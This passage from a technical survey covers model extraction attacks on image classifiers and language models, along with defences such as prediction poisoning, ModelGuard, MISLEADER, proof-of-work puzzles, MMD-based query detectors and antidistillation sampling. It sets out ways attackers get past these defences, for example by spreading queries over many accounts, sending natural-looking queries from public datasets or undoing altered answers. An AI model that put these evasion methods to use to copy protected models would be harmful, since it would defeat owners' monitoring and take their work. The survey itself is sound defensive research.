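The theorem is about small decision trees, but most of the victims in this report are neural networks. Since a neural network can compute a small decision tree, the theorem rules out a defence of this kind that is sound for every neural network, but not one that is sound for a particular network trained on photographs.

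Canetti and Karchmer's theorem doesn't apply directly to photo classifiers, because its inputs are strings of random bits. As images, these would be static, which the owner of a photo classifier can refuse without affecting legitimate users. Karchmer extended the covert method to some distributions in which the features are independent but not evenly split between 0 and 1, though only for functions that depend on a few of their inputs. This extension doesn't cover photographs either, because their pixels are far from independent.

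The theorem also doesn't specify how many queries a covert attacker needs. "Polynomial" covers both n² and n¹⁰, which for a 100-bit input are 10,000 and 100 billion billion. The security guarantee for the masks likewise applies only to long inputs. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has only about a million possible secrets, so an owner could try them all.

For most image classifiers, then, the total variation limit matters more in practice. It applies to any model, and an attacker with realistic pictures can benefit from it without cryptography.

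Both results assume that the owner has only the queries. Payment details, network addresses and other signs of identity can link accounts whose queries look unrelated. In simulations in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, an owner who already knew 30% of an attacker's accounts could use those accounts' queries to identify nearly all of the rest, if the owner was also given the size of the campaign and ideal thresholds.

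The paper also tries an active test, in which the owner slows down a suspicious group of accounts at randomly chosen times and checks whether their work moves to other accounts. In simulation, this caught every attack that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with automatic backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time.

An owner can change the answers as well as observe the queries, but random errors alone don't help much. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats any defence as a procedure that sometimes returns something other than the model's true answer, and shows that an attacker can overcome this with only a logarithmic factor more queries. If each answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong 20% of the time, independently, the majority of nine answers to the same question is wrong only 2% of the time. The owner can make simple repetition useless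 by always giving the same false answer to the same query, as Kariyappa and colleagues' five models do.

Canetti and Karchmer also have a version of Covert Learning for an observer who alters the answers. The learner mixes in test queries whose correct answers it already knows, and the observer can't tell these from the rest. An owner who falsifies enough answers to spoil the clone will therefore falsify some test answers too, so the attacker knows to stop. The owner has prevented the clone, but only by giving false answers to random-looking queries, including those from honest customers.

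## Defences that treat every query alike

An owner who can't tell attackers from customers can slightly alter the answers given to both. An attacker trains a clone on thousands of answers, while a customer acts on individual ones, so the owner can look for alterations that spoil the training but matter little to customers. This needs no detector, and an attacker usually gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. The owner has to limit how much any answer changes, though, because customers get the altered answers too.

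Defences usually limit the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities. If the answer for photograph A changes from 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 to 0.50, 0.25, 0.25, the distance is 0.4. The largest possible distance is 2, which occurs when all the probability moves from one class to another. An owner can also require the top class to stay the same.

### Steering the clone's training

The victim's answer tells the clone which way to adjust its weights. Each class has its own push, the adjustment that raises the clone's log-probability for that class fastest, and a training step adds up the pushes in the proportions the answer gives:

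update = Σ yₖ gₖ,

where yₖ is the probability of class k in the answer and gₖ is that class's push. Suppose a clone has only two weights, and its pushes for sparrow, finch and gull are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −2). The true answer for photograph A then gives an update of (0.60, 0.15).

*Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) alters the answer so that the copy's update turns as far as possible from its true direction. From the answers that give one class all the probability, the owner picks the one that turns the update most (here, gull) and mixes it into the true answer up to the L1 limit.

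Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, let the owner choose where to send the clone. Their method is gradient redirection, or GRAD. It scores each class by how far its push goes in the chosen direction, then moves probability from the lowest-scoring classes to the highest-scoring one. They prove that no other answer within the limit pushes the clone further that way. With a limit of 0.4 and GRAD aimed straight backwards, the two methods give:

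| Answer | Sparrow | Finch | Gull | Clone's update | Turned by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | (0.60, 0.15) | – |
| Prediction Poisoning | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | (0.05, −0.30) | 94° |
| GRAD | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (0.00, −0.25) | 104° |

A customer still sees "sparrow" as the top label in every row, though the probability of "gull" has risen from very low to one in four. Both altered answers turn the clone's training update by more than 90 degrees, so a small step in that direction moves the clone slightly further from the true answer.

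The owner doesn't have the clone's weights, so both methods calculate the pushes from a stand-in network and rely on the effect carrying over to the clone. Prediction Poisoning worked best when the stand-in had random, untrained weights. It also calculates the push for every class separately, which is slow when there are many classes. GRAD avoids this and adds roughly as much work as running the stand-in three more times.

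With 50,000 queries per attack, Orekondy and colleagues' Prediction Poisoning cut clone accuracy by 30% to 53% on handwritten digits and by 13% to 28% on birds, while the victim's accuracy fell by 1% to 2%. Mazeika and colleagues found the defence weaker on CIFAR-10, against an attacker who sent ImageNet pictures. With an L1 limit of 0.5, the clone's error was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% when the owner added random noise. The clone's error reached 22.6% only when the owner let the victim's error rise by five points. GRAD did better than the earlier methods at most of the limits tested.

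### Attackers who undo the alterations

An attacker who knows the defence can try to undo its changes to the model's answers before training a clone on them. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker a copy of the defence, which the attacker uses to build a large table of possible true answers and their altered versions. When an altered answer arrives, the attacker finds every true answer in the table whose altered version is close to it, and trains the clone on the average of those true answers.

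ModelGuard has two versions, and both limit the L1 distance and keep the top class. ModelGuard-W assumes that the attacker trains on the altered answers as they are, and looks for the most harmful answer within the limits. ModelGuard-S assumes a cleverer attacker and gives many different true answers the same altered one:

1. The owner keeps a list of past answers for each top class.
2. When a new query arrives, the owner goes through the list for its top class from the oldest entry and returns the first answer within the L1 limit.
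3. If no entry is close enough, the owner returns the true answer and adds it to the end of the list.

With a limit of 0.5, suppose photograph A arrives first and its answer goes on the sparrow list. A later sparrow with 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 lies 0.2 from A, so the customer gets A's answer. Photograph C, with 0.98, 0.01, 0.01, lies 0.56 from A and starts a new entry. An attacker who receives A's answer can't work out which of the nearby answers was the true one. Because the owner goes through the list in order, the same picture always gets the same answer. If the owner returned the nearest entry instead, a picture's answer could change as the list grew, which would reveal roughly where the true answer lay.

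Tang and colleagues set the limit at 1.0 and gave the attacker 50,000 ordinary photographs. In each cell below, the first figure is the accuracy of a clone that trained on the answers as they came, and the second is the accuracy under the strongest attack they tried:

| Victim's task | No defence | Prediction Poisoning | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | Hard labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 83.0 / 83.0% | 66.2 / 82.8% | 56.0 / 80.8% | 71.7 / 75.2% | 72.5 / 75.8% |
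| 200 bird species | 71.3 / 71.3% | 49.9 / 71.2% | 32.1 / 67.7% | 53.0 / 55.6% | 49.1 / 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0 / 66.0% | 59.4 / 65.3% | 53.1 / 62.5% | 57.5 / 59.7% | 55.5 / 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3 / 87.9% | 83.6 / 87.2% | 75.1 / 85.6% | 84.1 / 85.4% | 83.5 / 86.2% |

The strongest attack recovers nearly everything that Prediction Poisoning took away, and most of what ModelGuard-W did. ModelGuard-S resists this attack, but it protects the model only about as well as returning hard labels. Unlike hard labels, it leaves customers some useful probabilities. Customers can use these to spot unfamiliar pictures, for example, with an AUROC of at least 80% at limits up to 0.75, compared with 50% for hard labels.

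On CIFAR-10, even ModelGuard-S lowers the best clone's accuracy by only 2.5 points. Tang and colleagues conclude that defences that preserve the top class don't work well there, because with ten classes the top-class labels alone are enough to copy the model. These defences have no effect on an attacker who reads only the top class, so an owner who wants more protection has to return wrong classes to some users.

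### MISLEADER: practising against a simulated thief

*MISLEADER* argues that owners can no longer assume an attacker's queries will look unusual, because companies train large models on broad public data and an attacker may have data that is just as broad and relevant. Its defence, also called MISLEADER, therefore answers every query with a replacement for the victim model, trained to respond to customers as the victim would but to be hard to copy.

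Call the original victim V, the replacement D and the attacker's clone C. The owner wants to maximise

agreement of D with V on customers' pictures − λ × agreement of C with V on the attacker's pictures,

where λ sets how much weight copying gets. This is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another: the owner can't evaluate a candidate D without knowing what clone an attacker would get by training on it.

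The owner doesn't know what the attacker will send, so the training uses altered copies of the owner's own pictures instead:

1. The owner makes copies of the training pictures with random crops, flips, distortions, colour changes and conversions to grey.
2. A simulated clone takes a few training steps to match D's answers on the altered copies.
3. The owner adjusts D to match V and the correct labels on the original pictures, and also to move away from the simulated clone's answers on the altered copies.
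4. The owner repeats steps 2 and 3 for every batch of pictures.

In step 3, the owner rewards D when the clone disagrees with D, but the objective above concerns the clone's agreement with V. The clone can disagree with D while agreeing with V. For example, if V assigns "frog" a probability of 90%, D assigns it 50% and the clone assigns it 90%, the owner rewards D even though the clone has matched V exactly.

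The owner trains three such models with different architectures (an 18-layer ResNet, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121) and returns the average of their probabilities. The architectures differ because, in a CIFAR-10 test of each model alone against DFME, the clones were most accurate when their architecture matched the defender's. The owner has to run all three networks for each query, whereas in Kariyappa and colleagues' ensemble a secret rule picks one of five models.

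### How it compares

*MISLEADER* reports the accuracy of clones trained by DFME, which uses soft labels, and by the hard-label attack DFMS-HL. The clones here are 18-layer networks, and Prediction Poisoning and GRAD have an L1 limit of 1.0:

| Defence | DFME, CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL, CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL, CIFAR-100 | Defended model, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% | 72.57% | 94.91% |
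| Random noise | 84.28% | 84.02% | 72.43% | 93.98% |
| Prediction Poisoning | 78.06% | 84.06% | 71.83% | 94.58% |
| GRAD | 79.33% | 84.28% | 71.89% | 94.65% |
| MeCo | 51.68% | 76.86% | 59.30% | 94.17% |
| ACT | 46.57% | 73.93% | 55.38% | 94.31% |
| Dynamic Neural Fortresses | 53.91% | 76.51% | 52.98% | 94.34% |
| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 55.82% | 95.46% |

MISLEADER cuts the DFME clone's accuracy by more than half, and the defended model is slightly more accurate than the original. That gain is unsurprising, since an average of several models often beats a single one. On handwritten digits, the DFME clone's accuracy fell from 98.76% to 11.81%, close to random guessing, and ten times as many queries raised it only to 14.09%.

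The protection is much weaker against hard-label attacks. The DFMS-HL clone loses about 14 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 but still reaches 71%. MISLEADER beats ACT there by less than 3 points, which is about how much results varied between runs, and Dynamic Neural Fortresses does better on CIFAR-100. Prediction Poisoning and GRAD make almost no difference with hard labels.

The effect on DFME may be large partly because its gradient estimates are so fragile that rounding its images was enough to weaken the clone in Zhuang and colleagues' tests. DFMS-HL doesn't rely on such estimates, so it is a better guide to what a current attacker would lose.

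A third test used Knockoff Nets, where the clone reached 54.85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.39% with no defence and 68.50% with Kariyappa and colleagues' five models. The last two figures again come from Kariyappa and colleagues' 2021 paper, so they seem to describe a different victim, and some of the 30-point drop from the undefended result could be due to differences in setup. *MISLEADER* describes this attacker's pictures as similar to the training data but does not name the dataset they came from.

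### Which of these defences still need strange queries

*MISLEADER* says that nearly all existing defences assume out-of-distribution queries. Of the rivals in the table, it explains this dependence only for ACT, which it describes as fine-tuning the victim so that its output changes as much as possible on out-of-distribution data. MeCo, designed to resist data-free attacks, uses distributionally robust training, which prepares a model for the worst case among a range of input distributions. Dynamic Neural Fortresses uses a network that can answer after only some of its layers, which makes its answers to attackers more uncertain.

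The last column of the table shows that all four of the stronger defences, MISLEADER included, still classify at least 94% of real CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. An attacker with unlabelled pictures of the same kind would therefore get labels that are at least 94% correct, and could train on them as if they had come with the dataset. Shafran and colleagues found that clones trained on a victim's hard labels did nearly as well as clones trained on the true ones. So whatever protection these defences give against hard-label attacks must come from how they answer pictures that customers rarely send.

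This applies to MISLEADER even though the thief simulated in its training sends only cropped and recoloured photographs. Yet the defence's best results are against DFME, whose pictures look like static. The paper predicts that the altered photographs will overlap with attackers' queries but does not measure the overlap. It also leaves attackers who adapt to the defence for future work. An obvious adaptation would be to send realistic pictures and keep only the top class from each response.

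### What MISLEADER's theorems establish

*MISLEADER* offers two theorems in support of the defence. One concerns the gap between the owner's objective as measured on n training pictures and its value over all pictures. With high probability, this gap is at most

2B·R + B·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

B is the largest possible loss, R measures how flexible the models are (their Rademacher complexity), and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and 50,000 pictures, the last term is about 0.005, so a good training score should carry over to new pictures if R is small. The bound doesn't guarantee a good training score, and its proof assumes that the attacker's pictures come from the same distribution as the customers'.

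The other theorem compares the clone's loss on real pictures with its loss on the attacker's synthetic ones:

|loss on real pictures − loss on synthetic pictures| ≤ 2ρL·W

Here ρ and L limit how fast the loss and the models can change, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance the synthetic pictures would have to move to become the real ones. The designers argue that the ensemble may push the attacker's generator further from real pictures, which makes W larger and the model harder to copy.

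That doesn't follow, because the theorem gives only an upper bound. A larger distance loosens that bound but doesn't by itself make the clone worse. Suppose 2ρL is 1. The two losses can then differ by at most 0.1 when W is 0.1 and by at most 10 when W is 10, but they may still be equal in the second case. The impossible flowers were far from any real flower, yet the copy was exact, so its loss was zero on both kinds of input.

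The theorem also does not show that an ensemble increases W. Its result is more useful to the attacker, because if the synthetic pictures are close to real ones, W is small, and a clone that does well on the synthetic pictures must do nearly as well on real ones. An argument that relies on making W large would help only against attackers whose pictures are far from real, so it would again assume that the queries are out of distribution.

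### When customers and attackers send the same inputs

Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) propose a framework called Model Privacy. In most of their analysis, customers and attackers draw their queries independently from the same distribution. They measure harm to customers by the average error in the answers, and protection by the error of the best clone an attacker can train, in the worst case over the models the owner might have. The aim is to maximise protection for a fixed level of harm.

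Suppose the owner's model predicts a number, and the owner accepts a mean squared error of 0.01 in the answers customers receive. The owner could add or subtract 0.1 at random, independently for each query. An attacker who averages the answers to 100 nearby queries would then reduce the squared error to about 0.0001. If the owner instead adds 0.1 to every answer, averaging doesn't help, and the clone keeps the full error of 0.01.

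Wang and colleagues prove that this constant shift is the best possible defence, up to a constant factor, against an attacker who predicts by averaging the nearest recorded answers. No defence against this attacker can give the clone an error of a higher order than the customers' own. The result is similar for a classifier that separates two classes with a straight boundary. Flipping labels at random hardly slows the attacker, at least when the flip probability is well below half, while moving the boundary leaves a lasting error in the clone about as large as the customers' error.

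An owner who knows how the attacker trains can do better. If the attacker fits a polynomial and uses a standard criterion to choose its degree, the owner can add small errors to its answers that follow a higher-degree curve. The attacker then picks too high a degree, and the clone's error can become many times larger than the customers'. Wang and colleagues call this defence Order Disguise. It works by targeting a particular training method, which a real owner would seldom know.

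They also tested a classifier that flags toxic comments, built from a language model and trained on 159,566 comments from Wikipedia. With no defence, an attacker's copy reached 90% of its performance for about $10, assuming one cent per query, while labelling the training data at the same rate would have cost over $1,000. Randomly shuffling the probabilities barely hindered the attacker. Adaptive Misinformation had limited effect, especially when the queries came from the same source as the training data.

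Their own defence, Misleading Shift, finds the most common class among the attacker's queries and raises its log-probability by a constant in every answer. Suppose "normal" is the most common class, and a comment gets 0.60 for toxic and 0.40 for normal. With a constant of 1, the answer becomes 0.36 for toxic and 0.64 for normal. The clones put most comments in one class and were nearly useless at finding toxic ones. But a customer who sends similar comments gets the same shift, so a moderator relying on the shifted answer would let this comment through.

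The attackers in this test trained on the altered answers without trying to undo the change. An attacker who knew the constant could divide it out of soft labels and recover the true answers exactly, because different true answers always produce different altered ones. ModelGuard-S avoids this weakness by merging answers. With hard labels, neither attackers nor customers could undo the shift.

### Charging for answers instead of altering them

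An owner can also make extraction take more computation without changing the model's answers. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) make the customer's computer solve a puzzle for each batch of queries, as SAME does for suspicious ones. The owner sends a string of characters, and the customer has to find an ending that gives the string a hash (a scrambled, fixed-length summary) starting with a set number of zeros. Ten zeros take 1,024 attempts on average and twenty take about a million, while the owner can check the result with one calculation.

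Every user gets puzzles, but the owner sets their difficulty using a measure borrowed from differential privacy, the study of how much answers reveal about training data. For CIFAR-10, the owner trains 50 models on separate parts of the training data and has each vote on the query's class. The more the models disagree, the higher the query's score. The owner adds up an account's scores and compares the total with the one expected from a customer who sent the same number of in-distribution pictures. The time needed to solve a puzzle grows exponentially with the difference, roughly doubling for every 100 units at the paper's setting.

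So the price depends on familiarity after all. Models trained on the same kind of data agree about familiar pictures and disagree about strange ones. The timings on CIFAR-10 reflect this:

| Who is asking | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer with in-distribution pictures | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | – |
| Knockoff Nets, with CIFAR-100 pictures | 30,000 | 494 seconds | 24 hours | 87.8% |
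| DFME | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Attacker with unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The puzzles slow Knockoff Nets by a factor of about 170, but the attack still takes only about a day on one computer, and an attacker can divide the puzzles among several machines. DFME takes about nine times as long. An attacker could also open more accounts to keep each one's total low. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the puzzle difficulty for each query separately to prevent this, but have not tested it.

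An attacker who can work out how long the defence will delay each query may also choose queries with short delays. In a test on house-number digits that used a related measure to set the delays, Dziedzic and colleagues let the attacker pick the ImageNet pictures with the shortest ones. The attacker needed 254 seconds for 25,000 queries, about the same as an honest customer, and the clone reached 88.3% accuracy. Knockoff Nets took 247,506 seconds, nearly three days, to reach 92.5% with the same number of queries. On CIFAR-10, choosing pictures this way helped much less, and the attack still took 39 hours.

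The attacker with unlabelled CIFAR-10 pictures didn't need to know how much computing the defence demanded for each query. This attacker trained with MixMatch, which also learns from unlabelled pictures, and got the best clone in the table with 31 extra seconds of computing. Dziedzic and colleagues reply that an attacker may not be able to collect such pictures.

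## Synthesised and natural-looking queries against language models

An image classifier for retinas or road signs has a specific subject, so some inputs fall outside it. Text classifiers also have specific subjects, and a well-known early attack on them used nonsense queries. A chatbot has no specific subject, so defenders have had to reconsider what counts as a suspicious query.

### Copying a classifier with random words

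Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied models fine-tuned from BERT, a language network that Google trained on a large collection of unlabelled text and released to the public. Fine-tuning BERT to sort film reviews into positive and negative, for example, means adding a small output layer and training the combined network on labelled reviews. The attackers also started from BERT, but had no text from the victim models' tasks.

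The attackers made their queries in two ways. Some were words drawn at random from Wikipedia's vocabulary, such as the "film review" "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection", which the victim model rated 76.5% likely to be negative. Others were real sentences and paragraphs from Wikipedia. For tasks that need two related texts, the attackers made the second text from the first. For example, they made a question about a passage by taking a handful of its words, putting "what" or a similar word in front, and adding a question mark.

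| Victim's task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim | Clone, random words | Clone, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Find the answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | did not train | 66.8% |

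(The third row gives F1, a score out of 100 for how well the words of the answer match the correct ones. In the last row, always giving the commoner answer scores 62.1%.)

When trained using Wikipedia text as queries, the film-review clone was almost as accurate with hard labels (91.3%) as with soft ones (91.4%). With a tenth of the queries, which cost about $6, it still reached 89.6%.

Pretraining explains much of this success, as it did with images. Krishna and colleagues took a small question-answering network without pretraining and trained it on the victim's answers. It scored 70.3 when the training queries were real questions, 54.0 when they came from Wikipedia text and 43.2 when they were random words. The BERT clone scored 79.1 when trained on the same kind of random words. BERT already has a good representation of English, so the attacker needs the victim's answers only to learn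 the task.

The answers that victims gave to nonsense queries depended partly on their random starting weights. Krishna and colleagues trained five copies of the question-answering victim that differed only in those weights. The copies' answers matched each other with an F1 of 90.4 on real test questions, but only 41.2 on random words. The nonsense queries on which the five copies agreed produced better clones than the rest, but people could rarely guess the victims' answers to them. Three volunteers matched those answers about 22% of the time, compared with 77% on real questions.

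Nonsense queries are also easy to filter. Krishna and colleagues trained a detector on the victim model's internal features to distinguish the victim's own data from Wikipedia-based queries, and had the interface return random answers to any query the detector flagged. Its accuracy was at least 98.8% on Wikipedia-based queries and at least 99.1% on random words, which it had not seen in training. On real examples with their words shuffled, accuracy fell to 87.4% for one of the two tasks.

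They acknowledge that a detector trained on one kind of nonsense may miss another, and that honest customers send unfamiliar text too. They therefore recommend the filter only for tasks where an attacker can't easily collect real queries, such as answering questions about passages, and not for tasks that use easily collected text such as film reviews.

### What counts as unusual for a chatbot

That filter could work because the victim was trained on a few hundred thousand examples of one kind. A large language model is trained on much of the public web, so a school maths problem, a recipe in Finnish and a page of broken code all resemble something in its training data. Filtering out queries that don't resemble that data therefore excludes very little. It also excludes the wrong queries, since a contract that a customer's lawyer drafted this morning is new to the model, while the maths questions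 that an attacker uses to copy its reasoning are ordinary.

Detectors for chatbots therefore use a different reference set, the queries that customers have sent in the past. The out-of-distribution assumption becomes that an attacker's queries, taken together, differ from what customers usually ask. One maths question is not evidence of an attack, but ten thousand of them might be if 1.5% of the service's usual questions are mathematical.

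Judging text queries one at a time works badly. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that a detector built to spot anomalous text got an AUROC of 49.5% on individual extraction queries, which is no better than chance. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a query lies from the average ordinary query relative to the usual spread, got 70.1%.

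### Comparing two batches of traffic

Liu and colleagues propose comparing whole batches. Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard statistic for deciding whether two samples come from the same source. A small language network first turns each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. A formula then gives each pair of queries a similarity, from nearly 0 for unrelated queries to 1 for identical ones. The statistic needs only three averages:

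MMD² = (similarity within the reference batch) + (similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (similarity between the two batches)

Suppose past queries have an average similarity to each other of 0.30. If the new batch comes from ordinary customers, the average similarity within the batch and the average similarity between the batch and past queries are also about 0.30, so the result is about 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.30 = 0. An attacker who fills in a template sends queries that resemble each other more, say 0.70, and resemble past queries less, say 0.20, so the result is 0.30 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60.

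The owner uses it like this:

1. Collect past queries that are believed to be honest, and embed them.
2. Draw many pairs of batches from them and compute the MMD² of each pair. The value that 95% of the pairs stay below becomes the threshold.
3. When a new window of traffic arrives, compare it with 20 batches of past queries and average the results.
4. Raise an alarm if the average is above the threshold.

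The owner needs no examples of attacks. The window can hold one account's queries or everybody's.

Mixing an attacker's queries with ordinary ones weakens the signal, because MMD² falls with the square of the attacker's share. If a window full of template queries scores 0.60, one with 10% template queries scores 0.006 and one with 5% scores 0.0015. The owner can use larger windows to compensate, since chance variation in the score is roughly inversely proportional to the number of queries.

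Liu and colleagues tested windows of 1,500 queries on 14 pairings of an attack with a source of ordinary queries. They adapted older detectors to the same procedure. One was PRADA, which tests the distances between a customer's queries. Another was SEAT, a detector from 2021 that looks for unusual numbers of similar pairs. The table gives the share of windows that each flagged:

| Detector | No attack queries | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
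|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

Without the adaptations, PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms carried no information about text.

The MMD results are strong, but the honest traffic was unusually easy to model. In most pairings, the honest queries were all one kind of text, such as film reviews or news, while the attacker sent Wikipedia sentences or filled-in templates. A service that only classifies film reviews does get traffic that uniform, but a chatbot doesn't. The medical pairing was closer to chatbot traffic because its honest queries were medical questions from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations.

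Window size matters as much as the arithmetic suggests. On five of the pairings, with 5% of the queries coming from an attacker, the test caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100. The past traffic used as a reference must also be free of attacker queries. When 5% of the supposedly honest reference queries came from an attacker, the test flagged 62.7% of honest windows, and at 10% it flagged 93.9%.

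Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who picks queries that lower the MMD score. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but the clone's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. The test covered one attack on one film-review classifier, where the clone evidently learned less from text that looked like a customer's.

In October 2026, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* put MMD through a harder test on weekly traffic from WildChat. The threshold was meant to give false alarms in 1% of weeks, but it gave them in 11.6%. Real users change their interests from week to week and often ask about the same things at once, which batches drawn at random from old traffic don't reproduce. MMD caught 60% of campaigns that sent generated maths questions and 32% of those that sent generated programming tasks, but only 1% of those that sent a broad set of generated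 instructions.

### Templates and a fixed pool

In the same month, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* compared MMD, SEAT and PRADA on two attacks that differ mainly in where the queries come from. QEDKS starts from three seed questions and expands them into 498 questions from templates and 499 follow-ups to the victim's answers. SeqKD takes questions from a fixed pool and trains the clone on the victim's replies. Each attack sent 1,000 queries, which the detectors judged in batches of 50:

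| Detector | QEDKS batches flagged | SeqKD batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

These percentages come from only 20 batches per attack, so 5% is a single batch, and four batches of ordinary traffic, so PRADA's 25% is also one batch. A detector with no false alarms in four batches could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 53% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The gap between 100% and 0% is too wide to be luck, but the table doesn't show how many customers MMD or SEAT would wrongly flag.

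How to interpret the 0% also depends on where the ordinary queries came from, which the paper doesn't state. Four-fifths of SeqKD's query pool came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and the rest from eleven public question sets on subjects such as maths and science. If the ordinary queries came from the same pool, they were the same kind of text as SeqKD's, the total variation distance was close to zero, and no detector could have done much better than guessing. In that case the 0% confirms the theoretical limit but is weak evidence about MMD. If they came from somewhere else, the detectors missed a real difference.

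An attacker who takes real users' questions from a public collection gets past these detectors, and the clone is not necessarily less accurate as a result. With one pair of victim and clone, SeqKD reached 61.1% average accuracy over six tests and QEDKS reached 59.1%. With another pair, SeqKD reached 57.6% and QEDKS 63.3%.

Yushun Dong is an author of this benchmark, the MMD test and *MISLEADER*, and Shuze Liu led the benchmark and the MMD test. The team reports that its own detector caught none of the batches from one attack, so it at least did not tune the comparison in its own favour.

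### Answers that teach less

The owner of a language model can change its answers, as owners of classifiers do. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of probabilities. The customer sees only the text, so an attacker trains the clone on that. The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the working the model writes before its final answer.

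Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the victim draws its tokens. The aim is to prefer tokens that are plausible to a reader but harmful to a clone. The owner can't inspect the clone and uses a small stand-in model, as in the gradient-redirection defence for classifiers:

1. Before any queries arrive, the owner works out which change to the stand-in's weights would make it worse at some task, such as maths problems, and saves a second copy that has moved slightly that way.
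2. For each token the victim is about to write, the owner compares the probabilities that the stand-in and its worsened copy give to every candidate.
3. Candidates that the worsened copy finds likelier get a bonus, and the others get a penalty.

As a formula, the score of a token is

log p(token) / τ + λ × (log q′(token) − log q(token)) / ε,

where p is the victim's probability, q the stand-in's and q′ the worsened copy's. τ is the temperature, ε is the size of the worsening step, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The second term is a forward difference, the estimate that DFME uses to find a slope. It works because of a symmetry. If training on a token would make the stand-in worse, then a slightly worse stand-in finds that token likelier.

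Suppose the victim gives "therefore", "so" and "thus" probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the second term, before multiplying by λ, is −1, +1 and 0 for these words. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, the probabilities become 0.38, 0.52 and 0.10. A reader wouldn't notice "so" in place of "therefore", but the effect of such choices accumulates over thousands of tokens.

Savani and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems, with a clone of a different design from the stand-in. At a strength where the victim still solved 70% of the problems, the clone did worse than if it had never trained on the victim's answers. Raising the temperature did the same harm only when the victim's accuracy fell to 20%. Even 70% is a large loss of accuracy, since Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, measured the same victim's undefended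 accuracy at 88.8% on one of the two problem sets.

Readers may also notice the defence. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples in which the victim switched to another language partway through its reasoning on an English question but still got the answer right, so counting right answers misses this kind of damage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that defences break easily when the attacker continues to train the clone by reinforcement learning.

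Ma and colleagues leave the victim model unchanged and have a second language model rewrite its finished reasoning. The defence depends entirely on the instruction given to the rewriter, so they search for a good one automatically. A language model proposes instructions, the researchers train small stand-in clones on the rewritten text, and the instructions that most degrade those clones guide the next proposals.

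Clones trained on the rewritten reasoning solved fewer than 20% of the problems on both sets, and the largest fall in accuracy was 61.3%. The victim's accuracy rose by about 3% on one set and 22% on the other because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. This gain depends on the rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, being far larger than the 7-billion-parameter victim. The owner of the strongest model on the market has no better model to correct it. Rewriting every answer also takes computing time. Attackers who paraphrased the rewritten text before training got even worse clones.

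The October benchmark found much smaller effects. The figures are the clones' average accuracy after 1,000 queries. SODA, the third attack, trains the clone to prefer the victim's replies to its own:

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation Sampling | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.1% |

The largest drop is 3.5 points, and one clone improved. This is compatible with the original results, because the two tests measure different things. Ma and colleagues trained clones on long mathematical reasoning and tested them on mathematics. The benchmark's queries were mostly everyday chat, and its clones seem to have learned too little from them for a defence to make much difference. In its test of query budgets, which used other models, SeqKD clones scored 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000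 and 60.5% after 10,000. Both defences may still be useful for protecting reasoning text, as they were designed to do, but the benchmark provides no evidence that they are worth using on ordinary conversation.

### Attackers with many accounts

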